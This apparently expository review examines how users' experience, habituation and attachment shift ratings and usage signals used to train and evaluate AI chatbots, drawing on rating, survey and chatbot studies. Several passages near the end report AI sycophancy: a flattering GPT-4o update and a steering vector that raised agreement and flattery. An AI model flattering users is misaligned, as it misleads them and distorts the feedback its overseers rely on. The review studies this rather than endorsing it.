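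Ratings from employers on their first contract rose over the years in much the same way as those from employers with more than four earlier contracts. At any given time, the experienced employers' ratings were only slightly higher. Practice with the rating form can't explain the rise, because first-time raters had none. New employers seem to have adopted the current norm immediately, perhaps because they could see that nearly everyone had close to five stars.

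Filippas and colleagues argue that employers raise their ratings because they don't want to harm the freelancer. As high ratings become normal, a four-star rating does more damage, and employers become more reluctant to give one. A change in March 2015 provided a test. The platform began showing employers the average of each freelancer's private ratings, updating it only after five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. Private ratings then rose by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale relative to what the text of the reviews predicted. Fear of retaliation is an unlikely cause, since the ratings were still nearly anonymous. However, the researchers acknowledge that freelancers may have started telling employers how much the private ratings mattered.

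No freelancer loses work when a user gives a chatbot a thumbs-down, so this pressure should be weaker. Filippas and colleagues likewise expect less inflation in product ratings, but these can rise too. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, analysed more than five million English-language reviews from Vivino, a wine app. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the ratings that a model predicted from the text stayed at about 3.76. The rise was much smaller than in the labour market, and part of it could be due to sampling. The researchers collected only the 100 most recent reviews of each wine, so their early reviews come disproportionately from wines that few people reviewed later.

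Janssen and Ribar also compared experts, roughly the top fifth of users by number of followers, with everyone else. The experts had written about 100 reviews each on average and the others about 12, so this also roughly compares heavy and light users. Ratings rose in both groups, and neither group's ratings clearly rose faster. One set of figures in the paper shows a larger rise among experts (0.20 stars against 0.15), and another shows a slightly larger rise among non-experts (0.25 against 0.22). As in the labour market, the date of a rating mattered more than the rater's experience.

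### Repeated questions in surveys

Survey researchers have long worried about panel conditioning, in which taking part in a survey changes how people answer it later. They can see it in the US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate. The survey interviews each household monthly for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for another four. Each month's sample therefore contains eight groups, from households in their first interview to those in their eighth.

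Each group is meant to represent the same population in the same month, so all eight should report about the same unemployment rate. But households in their first interview have tended to report more unemployment than households in later ones, a pattern statisticians call rotation group bias. A shift in the norm can't explain this, because all the groups answer in the same month and differ mainly in how many times they have answered before.

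Factors other than conditioning could also cause the bias. Some households stop responding after the first interview, and interviewers are more likely to conduct that interview in person. Respondents may also learn that certain answers lead to more questions. The bias shows that experienced respondents can give different answers from new ones to the same question on the same date. But unemployment is a matter of fact rather than taste, so the bias doesn't show that people's use of a star scale drifts. A similar rotating panel could test whether experienced and new users rate chatbots differently.

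### Why side-by-side comparisons remove an offset

Scale drift affects AI training differently depending on the kind of feedback. Suppose a person rates answers A and B at the same moment. Leaving out noise, the difference between the ratings is

(a + b × v_A) − (a + b × v_B) = b × (v_A − v_B)

When two ratings by the same person in the same session are subtracted, any offset common to both cancels, whether the person is naturally generous, has become generous with practice, is having a good day or is following a norm that has shifted for everyone. The offset also cancels in a pairwise choice, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores.

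A thumbs-up has no second answer to cancel against. A simple model of a person's decision, with b set to 1, is

P(thumbs-up) = σ(a + v)

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose that everyone considers answer A better than answer B, with v at 1 for A and 0.5 for B. First-time users have an offset of −1 and repeat users have an offset of 0.

| | Thumbs-up from first-time users | Thumbs-up from repeat users |
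|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 73% |
| Answer B | 38% | 62% |

If each answer gets half its ratings from each group, A, the better answer, gets a thumbs-up 62% of the time and B 50%. If only first-time users rate A and only repeat users rate B, B wins by 62% to 50%. B still wins, by 57% to 55%, if 80% of A's ratings come from first-time users and 80% of B's come from repeat users. In a side-by-side comparison, each group would choose A 62% of the time.

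Pooling thumbs ratings from many people is therefore most misleading when different groups rate different answers. This can easily happen, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users of Copilot used it for different tasks than other users did, and a developer may release a new model to some users before others. The same problem arises when rating norms shift over time. If everyone becomes more generous between January and June, a model released in June will get more thumbs-up than an equally good one released in January.

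A reward model that takes the user's request into account avoids part of this problem. If programming questions attract generous raters, the model can learn to give every answer to a programming question a higher score, which doesn't affect how answers to the same question rank against each other. The rankings can change if the model instead links the higher ratings to features of the answers. Suppose repeat users get more technical answers because they ask more technical questions. The model may then learn to score technical language higher, even in answers to beginners.

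### When the offset doesn't cancel

The offsets cancel only when the same person judges both answers at the same time. If developers build pairs from separate ratings, for instance by treating an answer with a thumbs-up as better than another with a thumbs-down, and two different people gave those ratings, the difference includes the gap between their offsets. A mediocre answer approved by a generous person can then rank above a better answer rejected by a strict one. Using two ratings from the same person helps, but Koren's single-day adjustments suggest that even one person's offset may change from day to day.

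The offset also has to be the same for both answers. If a repeat user has become lenient towards long answers but not short ones, long answers keep that advantage in a direct comparison. A habit of choosing the answer on the left also biases the comparison, unless the developer randomises the order.

Asking how strongly a person prefers one answer over another can reintroduce the problem of shifting scale use. A user who gradually becomes readier to click "much better" has changed how they use the scale, even if their preferences are the same. Keeping only which answer the person preferred removes this kind of drift, but it also discards information about the strength of the preference.

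Changes in how carefully people choose also affect side-by-side choices. Suppose A's true score is 1 higher than B's, so attentive users choose A 73% of the time. If repeat users get bored with comparisons and click at random half the time, they choose A only about 62% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices would estimate the gap as 0.47 instead of 1. It would still score A higher, but another reward, such as one for brevity, could outweigh the smaller gap.

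Nor does a direct comparison remove a real change in what someone prefers, such as a growing distrust of confident answers.

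## How experience changes taste, skill and expectations

Experience can change what people think of a system, as well as how they score it. The first kind of change raises or lowers v, the true evaluation, in the model rating = a + b × v + e. Someone may acquire a taste for something they once disliked, or come to expect more after seeing something better. They can also learn to get better answers out of the same system, in which case their ratings rise even though they judge any particular answer as they always did.

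### Acquired tastes

McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, looked for changes in taste in 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films. The ratings came from Amazon, the wine site CellarTracker and two beer sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. The starting point was a standard recommender, which adds a term for taste to the simple prediction that Koren used for Netflix:

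predicted rating = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i

The first three terms are the overall average and the offsets for the person and the product, as in Koren's version. The last term, γ_u · γ_i, is how well the product suits the person's tastes. McAuley and Leskovec gave every term a separate version for each of five levels of experience. A person can therefore have different tastes at level 5 than at level 1, and a product can have a different average among people at each level.

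The data had no labels for experience, so the researchers inferred the experience level behind each rating. They required only that a person's level never fall from one rating to the next. People could start at any level, and some never reached the top.

The fitting alternates between two steps. With the levels held fixed, the algorithm fits the five recommenders, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring levels similar. With the recommenders held fixed, it finds the sequence of levels that best predicts each person's ratings. It repeats both steps until the levels stop changing. Suppose there are only two levels, and a person has given three ratings:

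| | Squared error at level 1 | Squared error at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second rating | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third rating | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Choosing the level with the smaller error for each rating would give the sequence 1, 2, 1, which breaks the rule. The sequence 1, 2, 2 has the smallest total error (0.6) of those that follow the rule, so the model places the person's move to level 2 at the second rating.

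The researchers tested the model on people's most recent reviews, which they had held back. Its squared error was on average 14% lower than a standard recommender's and 10% lower than that of a version in which the whole community moved through the five stages together. A person's own progress therefore predicted their ratings better than the calendar date did. Filippas and colleagues found the reverse in the labour market they studied, where new and experienced employers followed the same rising norm.

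McAuley and Leskovec call people at the top level experts and people at the bottom level beginners. On RateBeer, the two groups' ratings of a beer differed by up to half a star in either direction. Beginners gave higher ratings to almost all lagers, while experts gave higher ratings to almost all strong ales, which are more bitter. But the groups mostly agreed on which beers were good. Both disliked Bud Light and liked Firestone XV, though experts felt more strongly about each. Experts also agreed with each other more than beginners did when rating the same product. Their ratings were the easiest to predict in four of the five datasets. On RateBeer, the squared error was 0.30 for experts and 0.49 for beginners.

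Experts' stronger opinions showed up most clearly for films and on RateBeer, but not at all for wine. People also didn't become steadily easier to predict as they gained experience, since those at level 4 were the hardest to predict in three of the five datasets.

"Experience" is also an interpretation. The model finds the never-decreasing quantity that best predicts ratings, and that quantity could include scale drift because each level has its own offsets. Scale drift is a less likely explanation, though, because experts and beginners did not differ significantly in their average rating or in how widely their ratings varied across all products. If experts' ratings varied as much overall but experts agreed more on each product, more of the variation presumably came from the products themselves.

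### Slow learners leave

Part of the difference between experts and beginners could arise because some people stop reviewing. McAuley and Leskovec compared people who had posted nothing for six months with people who were still active. To follow the same people throughout, they used the first ten ratings of everyone with at least ten, and the first hundred of everyone with at least a hundred. Those who later left started at about the same level of experience as those who stayed but progressed more slowly, and the difference was visible after a few reviews.

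Comparing first-session scores can miss selection effects when people improve at different rates. Suppose 100 people start at level 1, and after ten reviews half have reached level 3 while the other half have not improved and leave. Those who remain average level 3, but the average for all 100 would have been 2. Their first-session scores would show no difference between those who stayed and those who left. A developer could easily conclude that the typical person gains two levels, when the average gain was one and half the people gained nothing.

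The departure of some reviewers therefore exaggerates the effect of experience, but it can't explain all of it, because the people who stayed did change. How often people posted also seems to matter. Reviewers who reached level 4 but not level 5 wrote about as many reviews per level as those who reached level 5, but took much longer. Two people with the same tenure could therefore differ considerably in experience. The results come mainly from committed reviewers, since McAuley and Leskovec pooled everyone with fewer than 50 ratings and modelled them as a single person.

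### Milder and harsher ratings

Other studies disagree about whether experience raises or lowers ratings. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers*, found that experienced reviewers of hotels and restaurants gave less extreme ratings than novices. On TripAdvisor, the most experienced reviewers gave weak hotels an average of 3.55 stars, compared with 3.41 from novices, and gave excellent hotels 4.40 stars, compared with 4.54 from novices.

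The researchers also followed 657 TripAdvisor reviewers over time and found that their ratings became milder as they wrote more reviews. Milder people writing more reviews can't explain this change, but it could occur because people start reviewing ordinary stays once reviewing becomes a habit.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that experienced reviewers consider more aspects of a stay, and that few hotels are excellent or terrible in every respect. In an experiment, they asked people to recall a good restaurant visit and rate either two or six aspects of it before giving an overall rating. Those who rated six aspects gave an average of 4.12 stars overall, compared with 4.36 for those who rated two. For bad visits, the difference was not statistically significant.

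Film ratings show a third pattern, in which experienced users choose better films but give lower ratings. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens found this in *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* (2025), which used data from the film sites IMDb and MovieLens and measured experience by the number of ratings a person had posted. The paper judged the quality of films by outside measures such as Academy Awards, and found that experienced users rated more than 98% of films lower than novices did. An earlier version of the paper (2023) attributes this to expectations, because people who usually watch good films judge each new one against a higher standard.

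The stricter viewers also tend to watch the better films, so average ratings can put films in the wrong order. When Bondi and colleagues corrected for this, the order of the two films changed in more than 8% of comparisons. Pooled thumbs ratings can also put answers in the wrong order when a stricter group rates the better answer.

A simple way to include expectations in the evaluation is

v = q + k × (q − r)

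where q is the quality of the film or answer, r is the quality the person has come to expect, and k is how strongly surprise or disappointment affects them. If q is 3 and k is 0.5, raising r from 3 to 4 lowers v from 3 to 2.5. In a side-by-side comparison r cancels, as an offset does, unless the person expects more of some answers than of others. For example, someone who has used a chatbot that cites its sources may now mark down only the answers that don't.

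The studies don't give developers a general rule for predicting whether experienced users will rate a chatbot higher or lower. The studies cover different products and define experience differently. For example, writing many hotel reviews may teach a person to weigh several aspects of a stay, while drinking many beers may change what they enjoy.

### Skill with AI assistants

People who have used an AI assistant for longer seem to get better results from it. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, studied a week of conversations from February 2026 for its Economic Index report *Learning curves*. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

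The long-tenure users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They also used Claude more for work, by 7 points, so some of the difference could have come from the tasks they chose. When Anthropic compared only conversations about the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, the gap fell to about 3 points. When it also accounted for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, study or personal reasons, the gap was about 4 points.

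These controls can't show that people learned. Early adopters may have been more technically skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have given up before February. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and observed nobody who had stopped using Claude. Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual Copilot users and found that task completion rose by only 0–2%. The products and periods differ, but their result suggests that much of Anthropic's gap could reflect who the long-tenure users are.

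The verdict on each conversation also comes from Claude, not the user. Claude can recognise success more easily when an experienced user states clearly what they want, so part of the gap could come from how success was measured.

If the gap is real, it would affect ratings even if nobody's standards changed. Suppose all users approve of 90% of successful conversations and 30% of unsuccessful ones, and newer users succeed 70% of the time while long-tenure users succeed 75% of the time. Newer users would then approve of 72% of their conversations and long-tenure users 75%. The difference would come from long-tenure users getting better answers, but a developer might conclude that they are easier to please.

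### Approvals and interruptions

Experience also changes how people supervise an AI system, which can make usage signals misleading. Claude Code is a version of Claude that writes and runs software on a person's computer. By default it asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it works.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

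Experienced users can approve fewer actions manually and interrupt more often without being less satisfied, so counting approvals as praise and interruptions as complaints can mislead a developer. A manual approval mostly means that the action may go ahead, and someone who has switched to automatic approval may have done so because they trust the system more. Interruptions can also rise without an increase in objections. Suppose a new user checks every action, refuses four and interrupts once, while an experienced user lets everything run and interrupts twice. The experienced user interrupts twice as often but objects only twice in total, compared with five times for the new user.

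People also interrupt for reasons other than dissatisfaction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and even a correction may show only that the first request was incomplete. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the person had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they wanted.

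Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Its other explanations are that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action by hand.

Selection could also contribute. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic didn't ask users for ratings in this study, so satisfaction could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

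### Adapting to an assistant's limits

People can also get better results by asking for less. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple examined how people first explored what a voice assistant could do, then adapted to it or gave up. They used logs from US smartphone users in 2021 and 2022, when such assistants were much more limited than today's chatbots.

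The researchers measured how unusual each request was with perplexity, which is high when the wording is hard for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" had a perplexity of 3.3, compared with 19.5 for "When is the rain supposed to start again". The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to a high-perplexity request as to a low-perplexity one.

In their first month, new users' requests had a perplexity about 30% higher than existing users' requests. The difference gradually disappeared over six months, partly because users with higher perplexity tended to leave. Those who soon stopped using the assistant had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. Xiu and colleagues think that the people who stayed also simplified their requests, but they don't report how much of the convergence came from each cause. They also couldn't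 identify new users directly, so they counted as new anyone who hadn't used the assistant during the first 60 days of the study, which would include some people returning after a break.

Users can become more satisfied by making simpler requests, even if the assistant serves them no better. Someone who wants to know how many inches of snow to expect may learn to ask only whether it will snow. The assistant then gives a helpful answer to a less useful question, and the developer can't tell from a high rating that the person wanted more. If repeat users supply most of the ratings, the developer will learn little about the requests those users have given up on.

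In a separate analysis of about 14,000 people, Xiu and colleagues estimated how one unhelpful response affected whether a person came back. After adjusting for device, request type and earlier activity, they found that it lowered the chance of returning. The reduction peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours and had faded after about a week.

They also worked out how much such departures would distort a survey of active users. If the number of active users is stable, a survey would overstate the share of satisfied users by about

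s × (1 − s) × Δp / (1 − (1 − s) × Δp)

where s is the true share and Δp is how much less likely dissatisfied people are to return. In their example, s is 60% and Δp is 0.3, so the survey would find that 68% were satisfied. However, a Δp of 0.3 is almost ten times the effect they measured for a single unhelpful response. With a Δp of 0.032, the survey would find just under 61%. The distortion would be large only if general dissatisfaction drove people away much more than one bad answer did.

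### Expectations from other chatbots

A first-time user of one system may be a repeat user of another. In *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions With a Motivational Interviewing Chatbot*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined whether this matters. Their chatbot, MIBot, used a counselling technique called motivational interviewing to help smokers find their own reasons to quit. It asked scripted questions, and a language model wrote short reflections on the answers.

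In November 2022, about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, 143 smokers talked to a chatbot called MIBot. Six months later, 129 different smokers talked to the same version. By then, 64% of them had used ChatGPT. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 in the first group and 0.66 in the second. The score combined a questionnaire about empathy, the tone of three words smokers used to describe the chatbot, and whether they suggested improvements. Of these three components, only the questionnaire score showed a statistically significant difference, falling from 0.77 to 0.72.

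If ChatGPT had raised people's expectations, those who knew it best should have been the least satisfied with MIBot. Within the second group, greater familiarity with ChatGPT was weakly correlated with lower satisfaction (−0.17), but Zhu and colleagues did not consider the correlation statistically significant. People who knew ChatGPT better were somewhat more likely to suggest improvements. The same team's earlier preprint, *Does Exposure to ChatGPT Change How Users Interact with a Motivational-Interviewing Chatbot?* (2024), used a different analysis and reported that greater familiarity did go with lower satisfaction, so the finding seems to depend on the method.

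The researchers suggest that expectations may have risen generally, even among people who had only heard about ChatGPT. But the second group was also more than three years older on average, and fewer of its members had recently tried to quit smoking. The same chatbot scored lower six months later, but the study provides only modest evidence that experience with ChatGPT was the reason.

The less satisfied group did not clearly benefit less. The study's main measure of success was the increase in people's confidence that they could quit, and this did not differ significantly between the groups. A developer who looked only at satisfaction might have concluded that MIBot had become less effective.

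If today's first-time users arrive with expectations formed elsewhere, they could rate a chatbot lower than repeat users who first tried it years ago, even if using the chatbot changes nobody's opinion of it.

### When experience makes a judgement better informed

Repeat users have seen how a system behaves over many sessions, so their judgement is better informed about faults that only show up with repetition. They are more likely than first-time users to notice, for example, that the system gives everyone the same advice or that it sounds confident whether or not it is right.

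Knowledge of the subject probably matters more than time spent with the tool when judging whether a single answer is correct. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how well each person understood their task. Under this rating, an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a Python program must follow.

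Sessions with novices ended in success, backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. The study measures how well people direct Claude, not how well they rate it, but one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A first-time user who knows the subject can therefore be well placed to judge an answer, while someone who has used Claude for a year may judge poorly when the subject is unfamiliar.

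Experience improves people's judgment only if they find out when they were wrong. A programmer whose code fails learns that an answer that looked good was wrong. Someone who asks about history and never checks the answers may just get more used to their style.

Agreement among experienced users is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because a community's members can come to agree by adopting the same conventions. McAuley and Leskovec found that experts agreed more but did not claim that experts were more accurate. Outside measures of quality can help, though they may have the same problem. People in the film industry decide the Academy Awards, which Bondi and colleagues used as a check.

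Experienced users may not be better judges than beginners of what people enjoy. A beer expert's high rating for a bitter ale is a poor guide to whether a beginner will like it. The same may be true of ratings for a chatbot's tone or level of detail, since repeat users may prefer short, technical answers that would confuse a newcomer. First-time users who are also new to the subject are better judges of whether an explanation makes sense to a beginner.

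## How repeated exposure changes liking and wanting

Repeated exposure can change how much a person enjoys a system, and so their true evaluation v, even if they have learned nothing new about it and expect no more of it than before. It can also change how strongly they feel drawn back, which a rating doesn't record. Psychologists have studied both changes for decades, mostly with food, music, pictures and drugs, and researchers have more recently looked for them in chatbot users.

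### Habituation and hedonic decline

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. *Habituation to pain*, a review, quotes a 2009 definition that excludes any weakening caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. A user has habituated if they stop smiling at a chatbot's jokes because they know its style, but not if they stop reading because their eyes are tired.

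Two reviews, *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* and *Learning in Plants*, list further features of habituation. The response falls quickly at first and then levels off. It weakens faster when repetitions come close together and recovers at least partly after a break. Habituation to one thing carries over to similar things, and a strong new stimulus can bring the response back.

Suppose a person's enjoyment of a chatbot, out of 100, after n earlier sessions is

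60 + 20 × e^(−0.3n)

Their enjoyment falls from 80 in the first session to 68 in the fourth and 61 in the eleventh. Most of the drop comes in the first few sessions, so a developer who grouped everyone past their first session would mix people who are still habituating with people who finished habituating long ago.

The other features of habituation complicate the comparison between first-time and repeat users. A person who had ten sessions in two days will probably have habituated more than one who spread them over ten months, so tenure is a poor guide to habituation. A repeat user who returns after a long break may respond much as they did at the start. Someone who has tired of one flattering chatbot may have little enthusiasm for a similar one, even in their first session with it. A new model release could also revive the interest of users who had habituated to the old one.

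Psychologists call the fall in enjoyment with repeated exposure hedonic decline, whatever causes it. With food, bodily signals such as fullness contribute. Psychologists also propose two other causes, which are changes in perception and people's reflections, such as the thought that they have had too much of something. Both of these could apply to a chatbot.

Recovery varies a great deal. In one experiment, people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. In another, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times and had hardly regained their enjoyment three weeks later. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* also distinguishes between individuals whose enjoyment stays flat, falls steadily or drops quickly. If those whose enjoyment drops quickly also stop using a product soonest, the remaining repeat users will show less decline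 than people in general would.

### Mere exposure

Exposure can also make people like something more. The psychologist Robert Zajonc drew attention to this mere-exposure effect in 1968. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to process, and another is that people are wary of anything new until they have encountered it a few times without harm.

An analysis that pooled 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking rises with exposure and then falls. The pattern held for things people see but not for things they hear. A study of faces, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, found no effect of repeated exposure on liking. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone from a face alone. Raters might hesitate in a similar way to judge a chatbot that behaves like a person.

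An inverted U can hide a change from anyone who looks at only two points. Suppose liking after n earlier exposures is

50 + 2n − 0.1n²

If each user's liking rises from 50 to 60 over the first ten exposures and falls back to 50 by the twentieth, a developer who compares first-time users with people who have used the system twenty times would find no gap and miss the change in between.

### Wanting without liking

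People usually want what they like, but wanting and liking can occur separately. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence for a theory of drug addiction that they proposed in 1993. The theory grew partly out of experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many researchers believed produced pleasure. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in certain brain regions never sought food, yet they still reacted to a sweet taste with facial expressions that indicate enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting and is not needed for liking.

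According to their theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive in vulnerable people. A cue associated with the drug then triggers a stronger urge to take it, even if the person enjoys the drug as much as before or less. The increased reactivity can last for months or years after someone stops. Many people never develop it; 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted.

People may also be unaware of what they want. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more. A questionnaire would have missed this preference.

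These accounts make different predictions about ratings and return visits:

| Process | Ratings as exposure grows | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation and hedonic decline | Fall, mostly early on, and recover after a break | Become rarer or more spaced out, if people return for enjoyment |
| Mere exposure | Rise from a neutral start, then level off or fall | Follow the ratings, if people return to what they like |
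| Increased wanting | Stay the same or fall | Continue or increase |

Falling ratings with steady visits would fit the last row but wouldn't prove it, because people also return to tools they don't enjoy, such as tax software, when they need them. Nobody has shown that chatbots cause the lasting brain changes that Robinson and Berridge describe for drugs. Chatbot users might still show the same pattern of liking and wanting, perhaps in a milder form and for other reasons.

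### A month with a warmer or colder AI

The most direct test is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which examines how people respond over time to an AI that tries to form a relationship with them. Such an AI jokes, expresses emotions, talks about itself as if it had lived experiences and shows interest in the user as a friend might.

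They varied this behaviour by changing the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out what to write. Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding answer, to learn a steering vector, which is a pattern of numbers that shifts the model towards one kind of answer. During each conversation, they replaced the activations at one layer of the model with

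activations + λ × steering vector

A positive λ made the AI warmer, and a negative λ made it colder and more formal. The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose in proportion to λ, and the answers remained coherent.

Participants could have undone a simpler instruction, such as "be friendly", by asking the AI to behave differently. In simulations of such requests, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. The version with λ = 0 was easy to override, so the main comparison is between the two warmer versions and the two colder ones.

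In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up, chosen to match the census on age, sex and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. They also randomly decided whether the AI would remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% took part up to the final session, and dropout didn't differ between versions. In a second trial, the researchers gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

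After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from rising ratings of the colder versions.

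The fall is consistent with habituation and the rise with mere exposure. But the rise may also have happened because people learned how to have more interesting conversations with a formal AI, or lowered their expectations of it. Kirk and colleagues summarised each change with a straight line, which can't show whether the fall was fastest at the start, as habituation predicts.

People rated the warmer versions only 0.2 points more helpful on average, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and the gap didn't change clearly over the month. They therefore seem to have tired of the warmth without changing their view of how useful the AI was.

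Emotional conversations also became less appealing relative to political ones. In the first session, people rated them 2.6 points more engaging, but that advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, they would have been about 1.6 points less engaging by the twentieth session. They also became less helpful by comparison. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations made no difference to any of these ratings.

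Engagingness peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the AI may have seemed excessive or false. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to λ = 0.28, which is closer to the most engaging level than to the strongest one.

In this trial, both first-time and repeat users preferred the warmer versions, but first impressions overstated the long-run advantage almost threefold. This supports OpenAI's view, stated after its flattering GPT-4o update, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

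### Could people have used the scale differently?

Scale drift might have caused the convergence without any change in enjoyment. Random assignment rules out a general change in the offset a as the cause, because such a change would have moved ratings of both kinds of AI equally.

A fall in the scale b is harder to dismiss. People who fill in the same form twenty times may get bored and give ratings closer to the midpoint. That would lower the scores of the warmer versions and raise those of the colder ones, which is what happened. Helpfulness scores would show no change, because they barely differed between versions to begin with.

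Other answers from the same people make general boredom with rating scales a less likely explanation. Each week, participants also rated statements about their attachment to the AI from 0 to 100, and the gap between emotional and political topics grew on some of them. It rose from 7.2 to 10.1 points for how much people relied on the AI, and from 4.2 to 9.3 for how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts. Boredom should have shrunk these gaps. But people answered the weekly questions only four times, so they may have been more careful with them than with the daily ones.

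It is also unclear whether participants tired of the AI's warmth or of its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, because the steering vector changed both. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of λ.

### Attachment rose as enjoyment fell

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with a statement that they felt sad their conversations with the AI had finished for the week. They also rated how well the AI understood them and how much they relied on it.

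| Weekly measure, 0–100 | Warmer versions' lead, averaged over the month | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | 6.0 points | Rose for all versions, slightly faster for warmer ones |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points | Fell for all versions, slightly faster for warmer ones |
| Reliance | 2.7 points | No clear overall trend reported |

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Growing attachment isn't necessarily a bad sign, since people in a long marriage may feel less excitement and more attachment than at first. The researchers were more concerned because people felt less understood over the weeks. The warmer versions also had no measurable effect on emotional or social health over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

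At the end of the month, participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Those who used the warmer versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who used the colder ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a month with a warmer AI increased their stated interest in AI companionship.

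In the trial's one test of behaviour, the researchers told participants that the AI's servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to it or leave immediately. Their pay was fixed, so those who stayed spent extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 among those who left. But the warmer versions didn't lead to more goodbyes than the colder ones on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest AI. Some participants may also have said goodbye out of politeness.

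### Doubts about the split

The trial gives stronger evidence that the appeal of a warm AI fades than that wanting grows at the same time. The first problem with the evidence on wanting is that participants didn't have to decide whether to come back, because the researchers set the schedule and paid them £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks. This helps when measuring enjoyment, because people who would otherwise have left kept giving ratings. But a developer who uses return visits as a signal can't learn from the trial whether participants would have returned unpaid.

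Separation distress is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Robinson and Berridge distinguish the urge that a cue triggers from the distress people feel when they can't have something, and argue that avoiding distress is not the main cause of addiction. Someone can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling any urge to book another. The question about future companionship is a better measure of wanting, but people have to predict their own behaviour to answer it.

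Most of the rise came in the last week, which adds to the doubt. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant losing access for good. Participants may have in effect answered a different question that week, rather than becoming steadily more attached.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month:

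| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

They interpret the 23.0% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. However, the table gives little sign that wanting had become independent of liking. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two changes had been unrelated. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

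The sorting also depends only on the direction of each person's trend, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. A late jump alone can produce an upward trend. For example, a straight line fitted to weekly distress scores of 40, 40, 40 and 50 rises by 3 points a week.

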